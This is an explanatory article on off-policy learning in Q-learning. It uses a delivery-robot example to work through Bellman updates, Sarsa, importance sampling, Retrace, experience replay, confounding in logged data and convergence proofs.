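# Off-policy learning in Q-learning and what it means for learning from logged data

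## Q-learning, behaviour policies and target policies

Q-learning is a method of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from numerical rewards how to make a sequence of decisions. The program estimates how much reward each available action will eventually bring, and corrects one of these estimates after every step. Christopher Watkins introduced the method in his 1989 doctoral thesis at Cambridge. Q-learning is best known for off-policy learning, which means learning the value of one way of acting from a record of a different one. The record may come from the program's own trial moves, an older version of the program, or a person. Off-policy learning makes Q-learning a natural starting point for learning to make decisions from logged data.

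### A robot and two corridors

Suppose a delivery robot works on one floor of an office building. Each trip starts in the lobby and ends at a dock on the far side, and two corridors connect them. The short corridor is crowded half of the time, and the robot can find out whether it is crowded only by driving through it. The long corridor is always clear and runs past the mail room, where the robot can pick up letters.

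The *state* is the situation the robot is in, which can be the lobby, the short corridor, the long corridor or the dock. An *action* is what the robot does there. In the lobby it can enter either corridor, and inside a corridor it can drive forward to the dock or turn back to the lobby. Each action brings a *reward*, a number that expresses what the designers want. Entering a corridor earns 0 and turning back earns −1. Driving forward earns 6 in the long corridor. In the short corridor it earns an average of 4, with 5 when the way is clear and 3 when it is crowded.

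Later rewards usually count for less than immediate ones. The *discount factor* γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, determines how much less. A reward that arrives k steps from now is multiplied by γ^k. With γ = 0.9, the reward of 6 at the end of the long corridor is worth 5.4 to a robot in the lobby, one step earlier.

States, actions, rewards, the discount factor and the probabilities of moving from state to state make up a *Markov decision process*. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. The robot's world would break this assumption if a crowd in the short corridor tended to linger from one trip to the next. A designer could fix that by including in the state whether the corridor was crowded on the last trip. Other cases are harder to fix. For medical treatment, Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020)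 suggest in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* a partially observed version of the model, since the learner sees symptoms and test results and has to infer the patient's condition.

### Policies and action values

A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Given a policy π, the *action value* Q^π(s,a) is the expected discounted sum of rewards after taking action a in state s and following π from then on.

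The last part of that definition matters because the same action in the same state can have different values depending on what the robot does afterwards. For example, turning back halfway down the long corridor is worth −1 + 0.9 × 3.6 = 2.24 if the robot's policy in the lobby is to take the short corridor and drive through, but −1 + 0.9 × 5.4 = 3.86 if its policy there is to take the long corridor.

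Q* is the action value under optimal play. It satisfies the *Bellman optimality equation*, which carries the name of the mathematician Richard Bellman:

Q*(s,a) = E[ r + γ maxₐ′ Q*(s′,a′) ]

Here r is the reward for taking action a in state s, s′ is the next state, and a′ ranges over the actions available there. E is the average over all the rewards and next states that might follow. The value of an action is its expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. The definition is sound even though Q* appears on both sides. Watkins and Dayan (1992) note in *Q-Learning* that the Q* values are unique even where several different policies are optimal.

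For the robot, working backwards from the dock gives every value.

| State | Action | Reward | Q* with γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long corridor | Drive forward | 6 | 6 |
| Short corridor | Drive forward | 5 or 3 | 4 |
| Lobby | Enter long corridor | 0 | 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 |
| Lobby | Enter short corridor | 0 | 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 |
| Either corridor | Turn back | −1 | −1 + 0.9 × 5.4 = 3.86 |

With these values, the robot can act optimally without further planning by taking the action with the highest value in each state. This is the *greedy policy*. The robot should enter the long corridor, and if it finds itself in the short one it should keep going, since that is worth 4 and turning back is worth 3.86. The second choice depends on γ. With γ = 0.95, turning back is worth 4.415, so the robot should go back for the mail.

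### The Q-learning update

Filling in the table required knowing in advance every reward and how often the short corridor is crowded. Dynamic programming, the classical family of methods for computing optimal policies, requires this kind of knowledge. One alternative is to estimate the probabilities, then compute as if the estimates were right. Watkins and Dayan cite earlier work showing that this assumption is harmful early in learning, when the estimates are still poor.

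Q-learning skips the model. It keeps a table of estimates Q(s,a), which may start at any values, and after each step it changes one entry:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

The learner was in state s, took action a, received reward r and arrived in state s′. The estimate Q(s,a) moves toward the *update target*, r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′). This target has the same form as the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, but uses one observed outcome instead of the average and current estimates instead of the true values. Using current estimates in the target is called *bootstrapping*. The learning rate α (alpha), between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves. If s′ ends the trip, the max term is zero.

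Suppose the robot's current estimate for entering the short corridor from the lobby is 3. Its estimates inside that corridor are 4 for driving forward and 2 for turning back, and α is 0.1. The robot enters the corridor and receives a reward of 0. The target is 0 + 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, so the estimate rises to 3 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 3.06. If the robot then turns back, the target for the earlier step is still 3.6, because it uses the highest estimate in the corridor, whichever action the robot takes next. This is why the one-step update needs no correction for the policy that chose the actions.

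Watkins and Dayan write the same rule as a weighted average, with weight 1 − α on the old estimate and α on the target. The rule leaves all other entries unchanged. They note that the steps "need not form a continuous sequence", so a step can begin in a different state from the one in which the previous step ended. This matters for logged data because the rule requires only a list of records, each holding a state, an action, a reward and a next state. A programmer can shuffle the records or pool them from ten robots.

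The estimates converge to Q* with probability 1 if the learner stores them in a table, reduces the learning rate suitably and keeps trying every action in every state. Replacing the table with a neural network removes that guarantee.

### Origin

Watkins came to Q-learning through animal behaviour. Behavioural ecologists were already using dynamic programming to calculate the best policy for an animal, and his thesis, *Learning from Delayed Rewards* (1989), examines how the animal itself might learn such a policy from experience. Animals were unlikely to be carrying out this calculation themselves. In the abstract, Watkins describes an incremental alternative that learns the values of actions directly, with no model of the environment and only a short memory for past situations. He also distinguishes there between learning an optimal policy and always following it, the idea behind off-policy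 learning.

On his web page *Turing Award 2025*, Watkins recalls how he came to develop Q-learning. At a machine learning workshop in California in 1987, he interrupted a talk to ask about animal learning. Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, liked the question and gave him some papers. One was a 1983 paper by Andrew Barto, Sutton and Charles Anderson about a program that learned to balance a pole. The program worked, but Watkins could see no theory that explained why. He found one in his employer's library, in a 1962 book on dynamic programming by Bellman and Stuart Dreyfus. The book assumed that the whole decision process was known. Watkins asked what a small animal could learn if it lived inside such a process and saw only one state at a time. One-step Q-learning was the simplest of several answers he worked out.

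Watkins's thesis only sketched a convergence proof. Peter Dayan pointed out that the sketch did not establish convergence with probability 1, and he and Watkins repaired it in their 1992 paper. The paper also credits Long-Ji Lin with developing Q-learning independently.

### Why a learner has to explore

A robot that always takes the action with the highest estimate can keep taking a worse route. Suppose all its estimates start at zero and it happens to take the short corridor on its first two trips. The first trip gives driving forward in that corridor a positive estimate, and the second adds part of that value to the estimate for choosing the short corridor from the lobby. The estimate for the long corridor is still zero, so the robot never enters it and keeps collecting a discounted reward of 3.6 per trip when it could have 5.4. More trips down the short corridor don't help, because they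 provide no information about the long one.

The usual remedy is *epsilon-greedy* exploration. With probability 1 − ε the learner takes the action with the highest estimate, and with probability ε it picks at random among all the actions. With two actions and ε = 0.1, the learner takes the greedy action 95% of the time and the other one 5%.

The *behaviour policy* generates the data. Here, that is the epsilon-greedy rule, including its random moves. The *target policy* is the policy whose value the learner estimates. In Q-learning, this is the greedy policy, because the update target uses a max.

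Epsilon-greedy exploration is crude. In a teaching example by Watkins, a learner with ε = 0.1 has to find a small rewarding area on a grid of 500 by 500 cells. Its value estimates spread outward from that area slowly and in uneven "fingers", and it falls into habitual, roundabout paths in regions where it has not yet found a good route. Starting with estimates above the true values would make it try everything, which works well on this grid but becomes wasteful in a larger world. Watkins considers reinforcement learning only half of an algorithm, which also needs a way to control exploration.

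### On-policy, off-policy and offline

A method is *on-policy* if it learns about the policy that generates the data, and *off-policy* if it learns about a different one. Murphy (2025), in the survey *Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates the difference with two closely related algorithms, Sarsa, which is on-policy, and Q-learning, which is off-policy. Sarsa's target uses the estimate for the action the learner actually takes next. For the robot that entered the short corridor and then turned back, Sarsa's target would be 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, compared with 3.6 for Q-learning. The target of 1.8 is right for Sarsa because it is estimating the value of a policy that sometimes turns back for no good reason.

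Off-policy learning can use a fixed dataset or one that keeps growing, and in most off-policy systems it keeps growing. In the standard arrangement, as Levine and colleagues describe it, each new version of the policy acts in the world and adds its experience to a replay buffer, which also holds experience from earlier versions. The learner trains on the mixture. It can discover its mistakes this way, because if it overrates an action, it will soon try that action and the lower-than-predicted result will enter the buffer.

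In *offline* reinforcement learning, the data are collected once, with a behaviour policy that may be unknown, and the learned policy is used only after training ends. Making Q-learning offline can take only a small change to the program. Levine and colleagues describe a general form of Q-learning in which each round collects some number of new steps and then makes some number of updates. Watkins's original method collects one step and makes one update per round, without storing older steps. Filling the buffer of stored steps in advance and setting the number of new steps to zero gives an offline method. The program still runs, but Levine and colleagues warn that many methods that can use off-policy data learn poorly from it alone.

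Watkins and Dayan noticed part of the difficulty early on. A learner with a memory can use each recorded step many times, but endless reuse leads to the best actions for the observed sample, which may differ from the best actions in the real environment. If the short corridor happened to be clear on nine of the ten trips in the robot's log, a learner that replayed the log forever would value driving through it at 4.8, although the true value is 4. It would need data from further trips to discover the error.

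Terms for the offline setting vary. Older papers call it "batch reinforcement learning", although "batch" can also mean a chunk of data that a learner processes before fetching the next one. Others call it "fully off-policy". *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), a thesis, notes that "off-policy", "batch" and "offline" can all describe learning from data collected beforehand, and uses "offline" only when no further data arrive, which is now the common usage.

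### Why use another policy's data

Learning by trial and error in the real world can be dangerous. Levine and colleagues' first example is medical treatment, where clinicians would hesitate to let even a fully trained policy choose treatments and would not allow a partly trained one to explore. Hospitals do, however, have records of past treatments, in which the physicians' decisions are the actions. Trial and error can also be dangerous in driving.

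In other settings, the obstacle is cost. A program learning to hold sales conversations needs to talk to many people. A company whose staff already handle such conversations can record them, and the records cover the task it wants to automate.

Robots can often practise safely, but a home robot might need a great deal of practice for each dish and each kitchen. Levine and colleagues imagine pooling all of the robot's past experience. If it had already made one soup with onions and meat and another with carrots and cucumbers, that experience might be enough for it to learn a soup with onions and carrots without new trials. They also point out that much of the progress in image and speech recognition came from increasingly large datasets. A method that has to collect new data for every new policy cannot easily use such datasets.

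The behaviour policy behind an archive can be almost anything. *Learning from the Test* (2026) lists random exploration, hand-written rules, expert demonstrations and previously trained agents as possible sources. The archive's owner may not know which source produced a given record, or how likely that source was to choose the recorded action. The Q-learning update can still use the record, because the update requires neither piece of information.

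## Why the update target ignores how the data were collected

Q-learning does not need the behaviour policy's probabilities because they cancel out of the expected update target. They do not cancel in methods that use the recorded next action or several consecutive recorded rewards, so those methods need corrections.

### The derivation

Let b(a|s) be the probability that the behaviour policy takes action a in state s. Let P(r,s′|s,a) be the probability that the environment responds with reward r and next state s′, and let d(s) be the share of records that start in state s. A record (s, a, r, s′) then appears in the data with probability

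d(s) × b(a|s) × P(r,s′|s,a)

The update changes only the entry for the recorded pair (s,a), so the relevant average is over records that share this pair. A record has probability d(s) × b(a|s) × P(r,s′|s,a), and its pair has probability d(s) × b(a|s). Dividing the first by the second gives the distribution of r and s′ among those records, which is P(r,s′|s,a). A cautious driver may enter the short corridor ten times and a reckless one a thousand times, but once in it, both face the same probabilities for the reward and next state.

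The behaviour policy could still enter through the action taken in s′. Q-learning replaces that action with a maximum over all the actions available there. For a given table of estimates Q, the expected target is therefore

E[target | s,a] = Σ P(r,s′|s,a) × [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′) ]

where the sum runs over all rewards and next states. The behaviour policy b appears nowhere in it. The expression is the right-hand side of the Bellman optimality equation, with current estimates in place of Q*.

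Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000) describe the same separation more generally in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*. They split a learning algorithm into a learning policy, which chooses the actions, and an update rule, which changes the estimates. In an off-policy algorithm, the two can be unrelated. Q-learning is off-policy because its target compares "hypothetical" actions that the learner may not have taken.

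### The targets of Sarsa and Expected Sarsa

Sarsa is named after the state, action, reward, next state and next action used in its update. Its target is r + γ Q(s′,a′), where a′ is the action that the behaviour policy b took in s′. Averaged over a′, the target equals r + γ Σ b(a′|s′) Q(s′,a′), so it depends on b.

Suppose a record has a reward of 1, γ is 0.9, and the next state has two actions, left with an estimate of 2 and right with an estimate of 5. In the log, the learner went left. Q-learning's target is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, and Sarsa's is 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8. If the learner had gone right, both targets would have been 5.5.

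*Expected Sarsa* averages the values of the possible next actions instead of using the value of the recorded one. Its target is r + γ Σ π(a′|s′) Q(s′,a′), where π is any policy the designer wants to evaluate. If π is the behaviour policy, the target has the same average as Sarsa's, without the noise from the random choice of a′. If π is the greedy policy, Expected Sarsa becomes Q-learning. The table compares the average targets in the example as the behaviour policy changes. In the last column, π is a fixed policy that goes right 80% of the time.

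| Chance that the behaviour policy goes left | Sarsa | Q-learning | Expected Sarsa, π goes right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.23 | 5.5 | 4.96 |
| 50% | 4.15 | 5.5 | 4.96 |
| 90% | 3.07 | 5.5 | 4.96 |

Only Sarsa's target depends on the action taken in the next state. The last column also shows that off-policy learning does not require the maximum. The learner can compute the next state's value from its stored estimates and any policy it chooses, so it doesn't need to know which action was taken there.

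Singh and colleagues point out that Q-learning and Sarsa have identical update rules when the behaviour policy is greedy.

### Importance sampling

A learner can also avoid bootstrapping by waiting until the end of an episode (one complete run of the task, such as a single delivery trip) and adding up the discounted rewards that followed (s,a). This sum is called the *return*. Averaging returns gives an estimate that does not depend on other estimates, but the behaviour policy chose every action after a, so the average converges to the value of (s,a) under the behaviour policy.

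*Importance sampling* is the standard statistical correction. It weights each outcome by how much more likely the outcome is under the target policy π than under the behaviour policy b. For a single choice, the reasoning fits on one line. If x(a) is the outcome of action a, then

Σ b(a) × [π(a)/b(a)] × x(a) = Σ π(a) × x(a)

The left side is the average of the weighted outcomes in the data, and the right side is the average outcome the target policy would have obtained. The method works only if b(a) is above zero wherever π(a) is, because an action that never occurs in the data has no outcomes to weight.

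For a whole return, the weight is the product of the ratios π/b over all the later actions. Precup, Sutton and Singh (2000), in *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, start the product at the action after (s,a), because Q(s,a) is by definition the value of having taken a in s. The environment's probabilities are the same under both policies and cancel, so the learner can compute the weight without a model of the environment, but it must know b.

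Weighting returns to correct for the behaviour policy can give estimates with high variance. Suppose the behaviour policy picks left or right at random, the target policy always goes right, and ten decisions follow (s,a). On average, only one episode in 1,024 consists entirely of right turns. It gets a weight of 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and all the others get zero. The weights average 1, as they should, but a learner with 500 episodes will probably have no usable return, and if it has one, that return dominates the estimate. Munos, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2016) note in *Safe and efficient off-policy reinforcement learning* that the variance can even be infinite. This can happen in tasks with loops, where episodes have no maximum length and the squared weights can grow faster than long episodes become rare.

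Precup and colleagues describe two ways to limit this problem. One is to divide by the sum of the weights instead of the number of episodes. This usually gives steadier estimates because a huge weight then appears in the denominator too, but it introduces a bias that vanishes as data accumulate. The other is to weight each reward separately, using only the ratios up to that point, since a reward cannot depend on later decisions. They tested their methods on 100 randomly generated decision problems, each with 100 states and two actions per state. The target policy chose the first action 80% of the time, and the behaviour policy chose it either 50% or 20% of the time. Their methods improved on both one-step learning and whole-return averaging.

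Applying importance sampling to the one-step example shows why Q-learning doesn't need it. Suppose the target policy is greedy and the behaviour policy goes left or right with equal probability. The importance sampling ratio is then 0 for left and 2 for right, so the corrected Sarsa target is 1 + 0.9 × 0 × 2 = 1 when the learner goes left and 1 + 0.9 × 2 × 5 = 10 when it goes right. The average is 5.5. Q-learning's target is 5.5 every time, because the maximum is exactly the expected next action value under the greedy policy.

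### How multi-step returns bring the behaviour policy back

One-step targets pass rewards back slowly. If the only reward comes at the end of a ten-step trip and all estimates start at zero, the first trip changes only the estimate for the last step, and it takes ten trips to change the estimate for the first step. A multi-step target speeds this up by adding several recorded rewards before it bootstraps, which helps most on long tasks. The two-step version is r₁ + γr₂ + γ² max Q, where the maximum is taken in the state reached after two steps.

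If the example is extended by one step, the average target depends on how often the behaviour policy goes left. After going left, the learner received a reward of 3 and the episode ended, so the two-step target is 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7, well below the one-step target of 5.5. If going right always gives 5, as its estimate predicts, the two-step target after a right turn is 5.5. The average two-step target is therefore 4.6 if the behaviour policy goes left half of the time and 3.88 if it goes left 90% of the time. The reward of 3 is new information, because the estimate for left was only 2. But the greedy policy would have gone right, so the two-step target is lowered by a left turn that policy would never make.

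More data of the same kind will not fix the error caused by uncorrected multi-step returns. Precup and colleagues describe uncorrected multi-step transitions as "contaminated by the behavior policy". *Q(λ) with Off-Policy Corrections* (Harutyunyan, Bellemare and colleagues, 2016) analyses a 1996 variant of Q-learning by Jing Peng and Ronald Williams, which averages uncorrected returns of different lengths. If that method converges, it converges to the values of a mixture of the greedy and behaviour policies, which differ from Q* unless the behaviour is always greedy.

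### Correcting multi-step returns

In his 1989 thesis, Watkins addressed this by stopping the return at the first non-greedy action and bootstrapping there. In the example, left is non-greedy, so the target goes back to 5.5. The method is called Q(λ), after a parameter λ (lambda) between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight the longer returns receive. At λ = 0, it is ordinary one-step Q-learning.

How many steps an update spans before a cut depends on the data. An epsilon-greedy learner with two actions and ε = 0.1 takes a non-greedy action 5% of the time, so on average it takes 19 greedy actions before a cut. If the data come from a policy that picks at random among four actions, three-quarters of the actions trigger a cut, and most updates span only one step, as in one-step Q-learning.

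Later methods replace the all-or-nothing cut with a graded one. Munos and colleagues put several of them into a common form:

target = one-step target + γ c₁ δ₁ + γ² c₁ c₂ δ₂ + …

The one-step target here is the Expected Sarsa target for the target policy π. Each δ (delta) is the difference between what a later recorded step produced and what the learner had estimated for it. In the example, going left turned out 1 better than expected, so δ₁ = 3 − 2 = 1. Each c is a *trace coefficient*, which determines how much of that difference reaches the earlier estimate. The coefficients multiply, so if one is zero, none of the differences after it reach the earlier estimate.

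Suppose π goes right 80% of the time and b goes left or right with equal probability. Left always yields 3 and right always yields 5, so the correct answer is 1 + 0.9 × (0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 5) = 5.14. The one-step target is 4.96, which is too low because it still uses the old estimate of 2 for left. The results below compare the methods with λ = 1.

| Method | Trace coefficient c | c for left, right | Target after left | Average target |
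|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | π/b | 0.4, 1.6 | 5.32 | 5.14 |
| Tree backup | λπ | 0.2, 0.8 | 5.14 | 5.05 |
| Retrace | λ × min(1, π/b) | 0.4, 1 | 5.32 | 5.14 |
| Uncorrected Q(λ) | λ | 1, 1 | 5.86 | 5.41 |

After a right turn, the prediction error is zero, so every method gives 4.96. The averages differ only while the estimate for left is wrong, and all four methods give 5.14 once that estimate reaches 3.

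*Tree backup*, which Precup and colleagues introduced, keeps the stored estimates for the actions the learner did not take and replaces the estimate for the action it did take with the newly observed outcome. It then weights them all by the target policy's probabilities. It does not use the behaviour policy b, so b can be unknown, change over time and depend on the past, provided it never stops visiting any state-action pair. This makes tree backup attractive for data of uncertain origin. However, it discards information even when nothing needs correcting. If the target policy chooses between two actions with equal probability, the coefficients shrink to 1/32 after five actions, even for data that the target policy itself generated.

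*Retrace*, the method of Munos and colleagues, caps each importance-sampling ratio at 1, so the product of the ratios can never explode. If the data come from the target policy, every ratio is exactly 1 and Retrace uses the full return. Data from a very different policy have many small ratios, which automatically shorten the return.

Munos and colleagues prove that any coefficient c between 0 and π/b is safe. After an update, the error in Q(s,a) is a weighted sum of the old errors at later states. The weight on each later action is proportional to π − b × c, which is never negative if c is at most π/b. The weights add up to at most γ, so after the expected update the largest error is at most γ times what it was before. The proof extends to target policies that grow greedier over time, if the starting estimates are low enough. It also shows that Watkins's Q(λ) converges, which no one had proved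 in the 27 years since his thesis.

Retrace generally needs the behaviour policy's probabilities, which many archives lack, but it doesn't need them when the target policy is strictly greedy. The ratio of target to behaviour probability is then zero for a non-greedy action and at least 1 for the greedy one, so truncating it at 1 leaves only zeros and ones. *TBQ(σ)* (2019) criticises Retrace because, with a greedy target, it is identical to tree backup and uses data inefficiently. Both methods then cut the trace at the first non-greedy action, as Watkins did.

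Harutyunyan and colleagues studied a learner that never cuts traces. Their Q(λ) sets every coefficient to λ and relies on the value estimates for the correction. If the estimate for left is accurate, the surprise after a left turn averages zero and does no harm, however often the behaviour policy goes left. But while the estimates are still wrong, long returns can feed errors back faster than learning removes them.

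Their convergence condition limits λ according to how far apart the policies are. Let D be the sum over actions of the absolute differences between π and b, in the state where this sum is largest. D runs from 0 for identical policies to 2 for policies with no action in common. For a fixed target policy, the method converges if

λ × D < (1 − γ)/γ

In the example, D is 0.6 and γ is 0.9, so convergence is guaranteed only for λ below about 0.19, not for the λ = 1 in the table. For learning the greedy policy, the convergence proof covers only λ < (1 − γ)/(2γ), whatever the behaviour policy. This limit is 0.056 for γ = 0.9 and 0.005 for γ = 0.99, which makes the method barely different from one-step Q-learning.

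They suspected that the true limit for the greedy case also depends on D, and tested this on a simulated bicycle that the learner had to balance and steer to a goal. After 500,000 training episodes, higher values of λ gave better results until the estimates diverged. Divergence began at a lower λ when the learner explored more, and λ = 1 stopped diverging at the exploration rate that the fixed-policy formula predicts. The test covered only one task, with five runs per setting, and the learner interpolated its values on a grid instead of storing them in a table. The results make the conjecture plausible, but the paper does not prove it.

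Practitioners have often skipped the corrections. *Adaptive Trade-Offs in Off-Policy Learning* (2019) cites Rainbow and R2D2, two programs that learned to play Atari video games using plain multi-step targets like the 3.7 above, and a 2019 experimental comparison in which uncorrected updates frequently beat corrected ones. It explains that uncorrected targets lead to slightly wrong values but are much less noisy than targets corrected by importance sampling. *Trajectory-Aware Eligibility Traces* (2023) likewise says the variance of plain importance sampling is extreme enough to make it "largely impractical". Liu's course notes, *Q-Learning and Value-Based RL*, list the usual ways to limit the error, such as keeping the number of steps small and using recent data. Both keep the recorded actions close to the ones the greedy policy would take. The actions in an old archive from a very different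 policy are not close in this way, so success on Atari is weak evidence that uncorrected returns are safe there.

### What the behaviour policy still decides

The cancellation in the derivation holds for a fixed table of estimates. The behaviour policy still affects the estimates in that table, because it determines which state-action pairs the learner updates and how often.

In the example, the target of 5.5 depends on the estimate of 5 for going right. If the behaviour policy goes right only once in every thousand visits to the state, the learner corrects that estimate only once in every thousand visits. If the policy never goes right, the 5 is just an initial value or a neural network's extrapolation. The target is still 5.5, and the learner will use the unsupported number to update its estimates for every earlier state that leads there.

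*Lecture 12*, a set of slides from a McGill University course on reinforcement learning, divides off-policy learning into an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem is to correct the target for future actions, which importance sampling can do. The hard problem is that the learner updates each state in proportion to how often the behaviour policy visits it. When values are stored in a table, these proportions affect only the speed of learning, as long as every state-action pair keeps appearing, but they matter much more when states share parameters.

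### An assumption about the recorded state

The derivation also assumes that, given s and a, the reward and next state have the same distribution regardless of how a was chosen. This follows from the Markov assumption, which Singh and colleagues also make. For logged data, the recorded state must therefore include everything that influenced both the action and the outcome.

Suppose a person steers the delivery robot from the lobby, can see through a glass door whether the short corridor is crowded, and sends the robot that way only when it is clear. The log records the state only as "lobby", without noting whether the corridor was crowded. Every recorded drive through the short corridor then earns 5, so Q-learning values driving through at 5 and choosing that corridor from the lobby at 4.5. The true values for a robot that cannot see through the door are 4 and 3.6. If the reward for the long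 corridor were 4.8 instead of 6, choosing it from the lobby would be worth 4.32, and the robot would wrongly choose the short corridor because of this error.

A hidden factor biases the estimate only if it influences both the action and the outcome. If the person could not see the crowd either, the crowd would affect only the outcome. The log would then contain clear and crowded trips in their true proportions, and the estimate would average out to 4. A hidden influence on the action alone, such as the person's habit of alternating corridors, is also harmless. Factors that influence both are common in records of human decisions, where a doctor may react to something about a patient that is not recorded in the chart. Collecting more records of the same kind does not remove the bias, and neither does importance sampling based on the recorded state.

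### Experience replay

Because Q-learning is off-policy, it can learn from a replay buffer of old experience. Long-Ji Lin introduced this practice, known as *experience replay*, in 1992. Munos and colleagues note that it became popular again with deep reinforcement learning. The best-known example is DQN (deep Q-network), a 2015 program in which DeepMind combined Q-learning with a neural network to play Atari games.

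DQN acts with an epsilon-greedy policy and stores each step as (s, a, r, s′). It then draws a random batch of stored steps, computes a target for each one, and adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between its estimates and the targets. Drawing steps at random breaks up the runs of similar situations that occur when experience is processed in order. The targets come from a second copy of the network, which DQN updates only occasionally so that the targets do not shift at every step.

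Some stored steps come from a policy that the learner no longer follows. They are still valid because the distribution of r and s′ given (s,a) has not changed. A stored step contains no target, so the learner computes a new one from its current estimates each time it reuses the step. If the estimate for going right has risen from 5 to 6 since the learner stored the example step, the target for that step is now 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4.

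Sarsa cannot reuse its memory in this way because its stored next actions come from a series of old policies. Replaying them would teach it the value of a mixture of policies that the agent no longer follows. Expected Sarsa can reuse its memory because it averages over the next actions with the current policy's probabilities. Replaying multi-step returns brings back the problem of the recorded left turn. Munos and colleagues propose Retrace for several uses, including learning from full returns in replayed data.

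Stored records stay valid for replay when the learner's policy changes, but they can become wrong when the environment changes. If the mail room closes and the long corridor no longer gives a reward of 6, every stored trip through the corridor becomes misleading, and the learner has to discard those records or wait for new ones to outnumber them.

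## Learning the greedy policy while exploring: proofs and small experiments

Q-learning with a table of estimates converges to Q* under any behaviour policy that keeps trying every action in every state, but only in the limit of infinite data. It can need an enormous amount of experience to get close to Q*, and until then it can collect less reward than a more cautious method and overestimate the values of its actions.

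### The convergence theorem

Watkins and Dayan's 1992 theorem applies to problems with finitely many states and actions, bounded rewards and a discount factor below 1. Let α₁, α₂, α₃, … be the learning rates, each between 0 and 1, that the learner uses on successive visits to one state-action pair. For every pair, they must satisfy

α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + … = ∞  and  α₁² + α₂² + α₃² + … < ∞

Every estimate Q(s,a) then converges to Q*(s,a) with probability 1. Regehr and Ayoub (2021) note in *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely* that the first condition already implies infinitely many visits to every pair, because a finite number of rates cannot add up to infinity.

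The infinite sum allows an estimate to move any distance from its starting value. If the rates were 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the estimate would keep 29% of its starting value however much data arrived. The finite sum of squares makes the noise shrink to zero. With a constant rate of 0.1, the robot's estimate for driving through the short corridor, where the reward is 5 or 3 with equal probability, would keep fluctuating around 4 with a standard deviation of about 0.23. The rates 1, 1/2, 1/3, … meet both conditions, and they make the estimate a plain average of all the targets so far.

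### Why the estimates converge

Jaakkola, Jordan and Singh (1993), in *On the Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Dynamic Programming Algorithms*, treat each target as an expected value plus random noise. Let M be the largest error anywhere in the table, so that every Q(s,a) is within M of Q*(s,a). By the Bellman equation, the expected target for a pair differs from its true value by

γ Σ P(s′|s,a) × [ maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′) − maxₐ′ Q*(s′,a′) ]

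If every estimate in a state is within M of its true value, the highest estimate there is within M of the highest true value. Averaging over next states does not increase this error, and discounting multiplies it by γ, so the expected target is within γM of the true value.

For example, if γ = 0.9 and the largest error is 2, every expected target is within 1.8 of its true value. Once the learner has visited every pair often enough, every estimate is within about 1.8 of its true value too. Repeating the argument gives 1.62, and seven rounds cut the error by more than half. Each round lasts until the least-visited pair has had enough visits.

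The noise averages zero, and the learning-rate conditions make it cancel out over many updates. This part of the argument comes from stochastic approximation, the theory of finding a quantity from noisy measurements, which Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro founded in 1951. Jaakkola and colleagues had to extend the standard results because the shrinking applies to the largest error in the table. Their version requires only that the rewards have bounded variance, and it allows γ = 1 if every policy eventually ends the episode.

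The behaviour policy matters to this argument only through the visits it produces. It can change during learning and depend on the full history, as long as the next state still follows P. But a finite dataset can't supply infinitely many fresh visits, so the theorem applies to an endless stream of data.

Watkins and Dayan's own proof works differently, and Regehr and Ayoub explain it in detail. It constructs an artificial decision problem, the *action-replay process*, from the learner's record. Taking action a in state s replays one of the recorded visits to that pair. With a constant learning rate of 0.1, the process picks the latest visit with probability 0.1, the one before it with probability 0.09, and so on. If it picks none, it ends with no further reward, which matches a table that started at zero. After replaying a visit, it moves to the next state recorded for that visit and may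 use only older records from then on.

At every step, Q-learning's estimates are exactly the optimal action values of this artificial problem, which is built from its own log. As visits accumulate and the learning rates shrink as required, the problem's rewards and transition probabilities approach those of the real environment, so the estimates approach Q*.

### What Sarsa needs in addition

Sarsa's target uses the action a′ that the learner takes next, so it equals Q-learning's target plus γ[Q(s′,a′) − max Q(s′,·)]. This extra term is negative whenever the learner makes a non-greedy move. In the robot's long corridor, driving forward is worth 6 and turning back is worth 3.86. If the robot turns back 5% of the time, the value of entering the corridor falls by 0.9 × 0.05 × 2.14, or about 0.1.

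Singh and colleagues prove that Sarsa converges to Q* if this extra term goes to zero. The learner must keep trying every action in every state, but its policy must become greedy in the limit. They call such policies GLIE, for "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration". One example is epsilon-greedy exploration with ε = c/n on the nth visit to a state, where c is between 0 and 1. The exploration rate goes to zero, but the sum c + c/2 + c/3 + … is infinite, so random choices never stop.

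With c = 0.5, a learner makes fewer than four random choices on average in its first 1,000 visits to a state and only about seven in its first million, so it would be slow to notice a change in the environment. With a fixed exploration rate, Sarsa can still adapt, and Singh and colleagues show that it converges to the best behaviour available to a learner that has to keep exploring at that rate.

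Q-learning can use either kind of exploration, or choose its actions completely at random. A purely greedy learner can get stuck, like the robot that never tries the long corridor, but it can still work well on some problems. Singh and colleagues point out that greedy learners had produced a world-class backgammon program and good elevator controllers.

### A computer-checked proof

Convergence proofs of this kind are easy to get wrong. *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (Zhang, 2025) cites a peer-reviewed paper on another off-policy method. An erratum was later published because one of that paper's main results was false. Zhang therefore wrote a convergence proof for Q-learning in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every logical step. It was the first such proof for Q-learning on data from a continuous run of experience, where each state depends on the one before.

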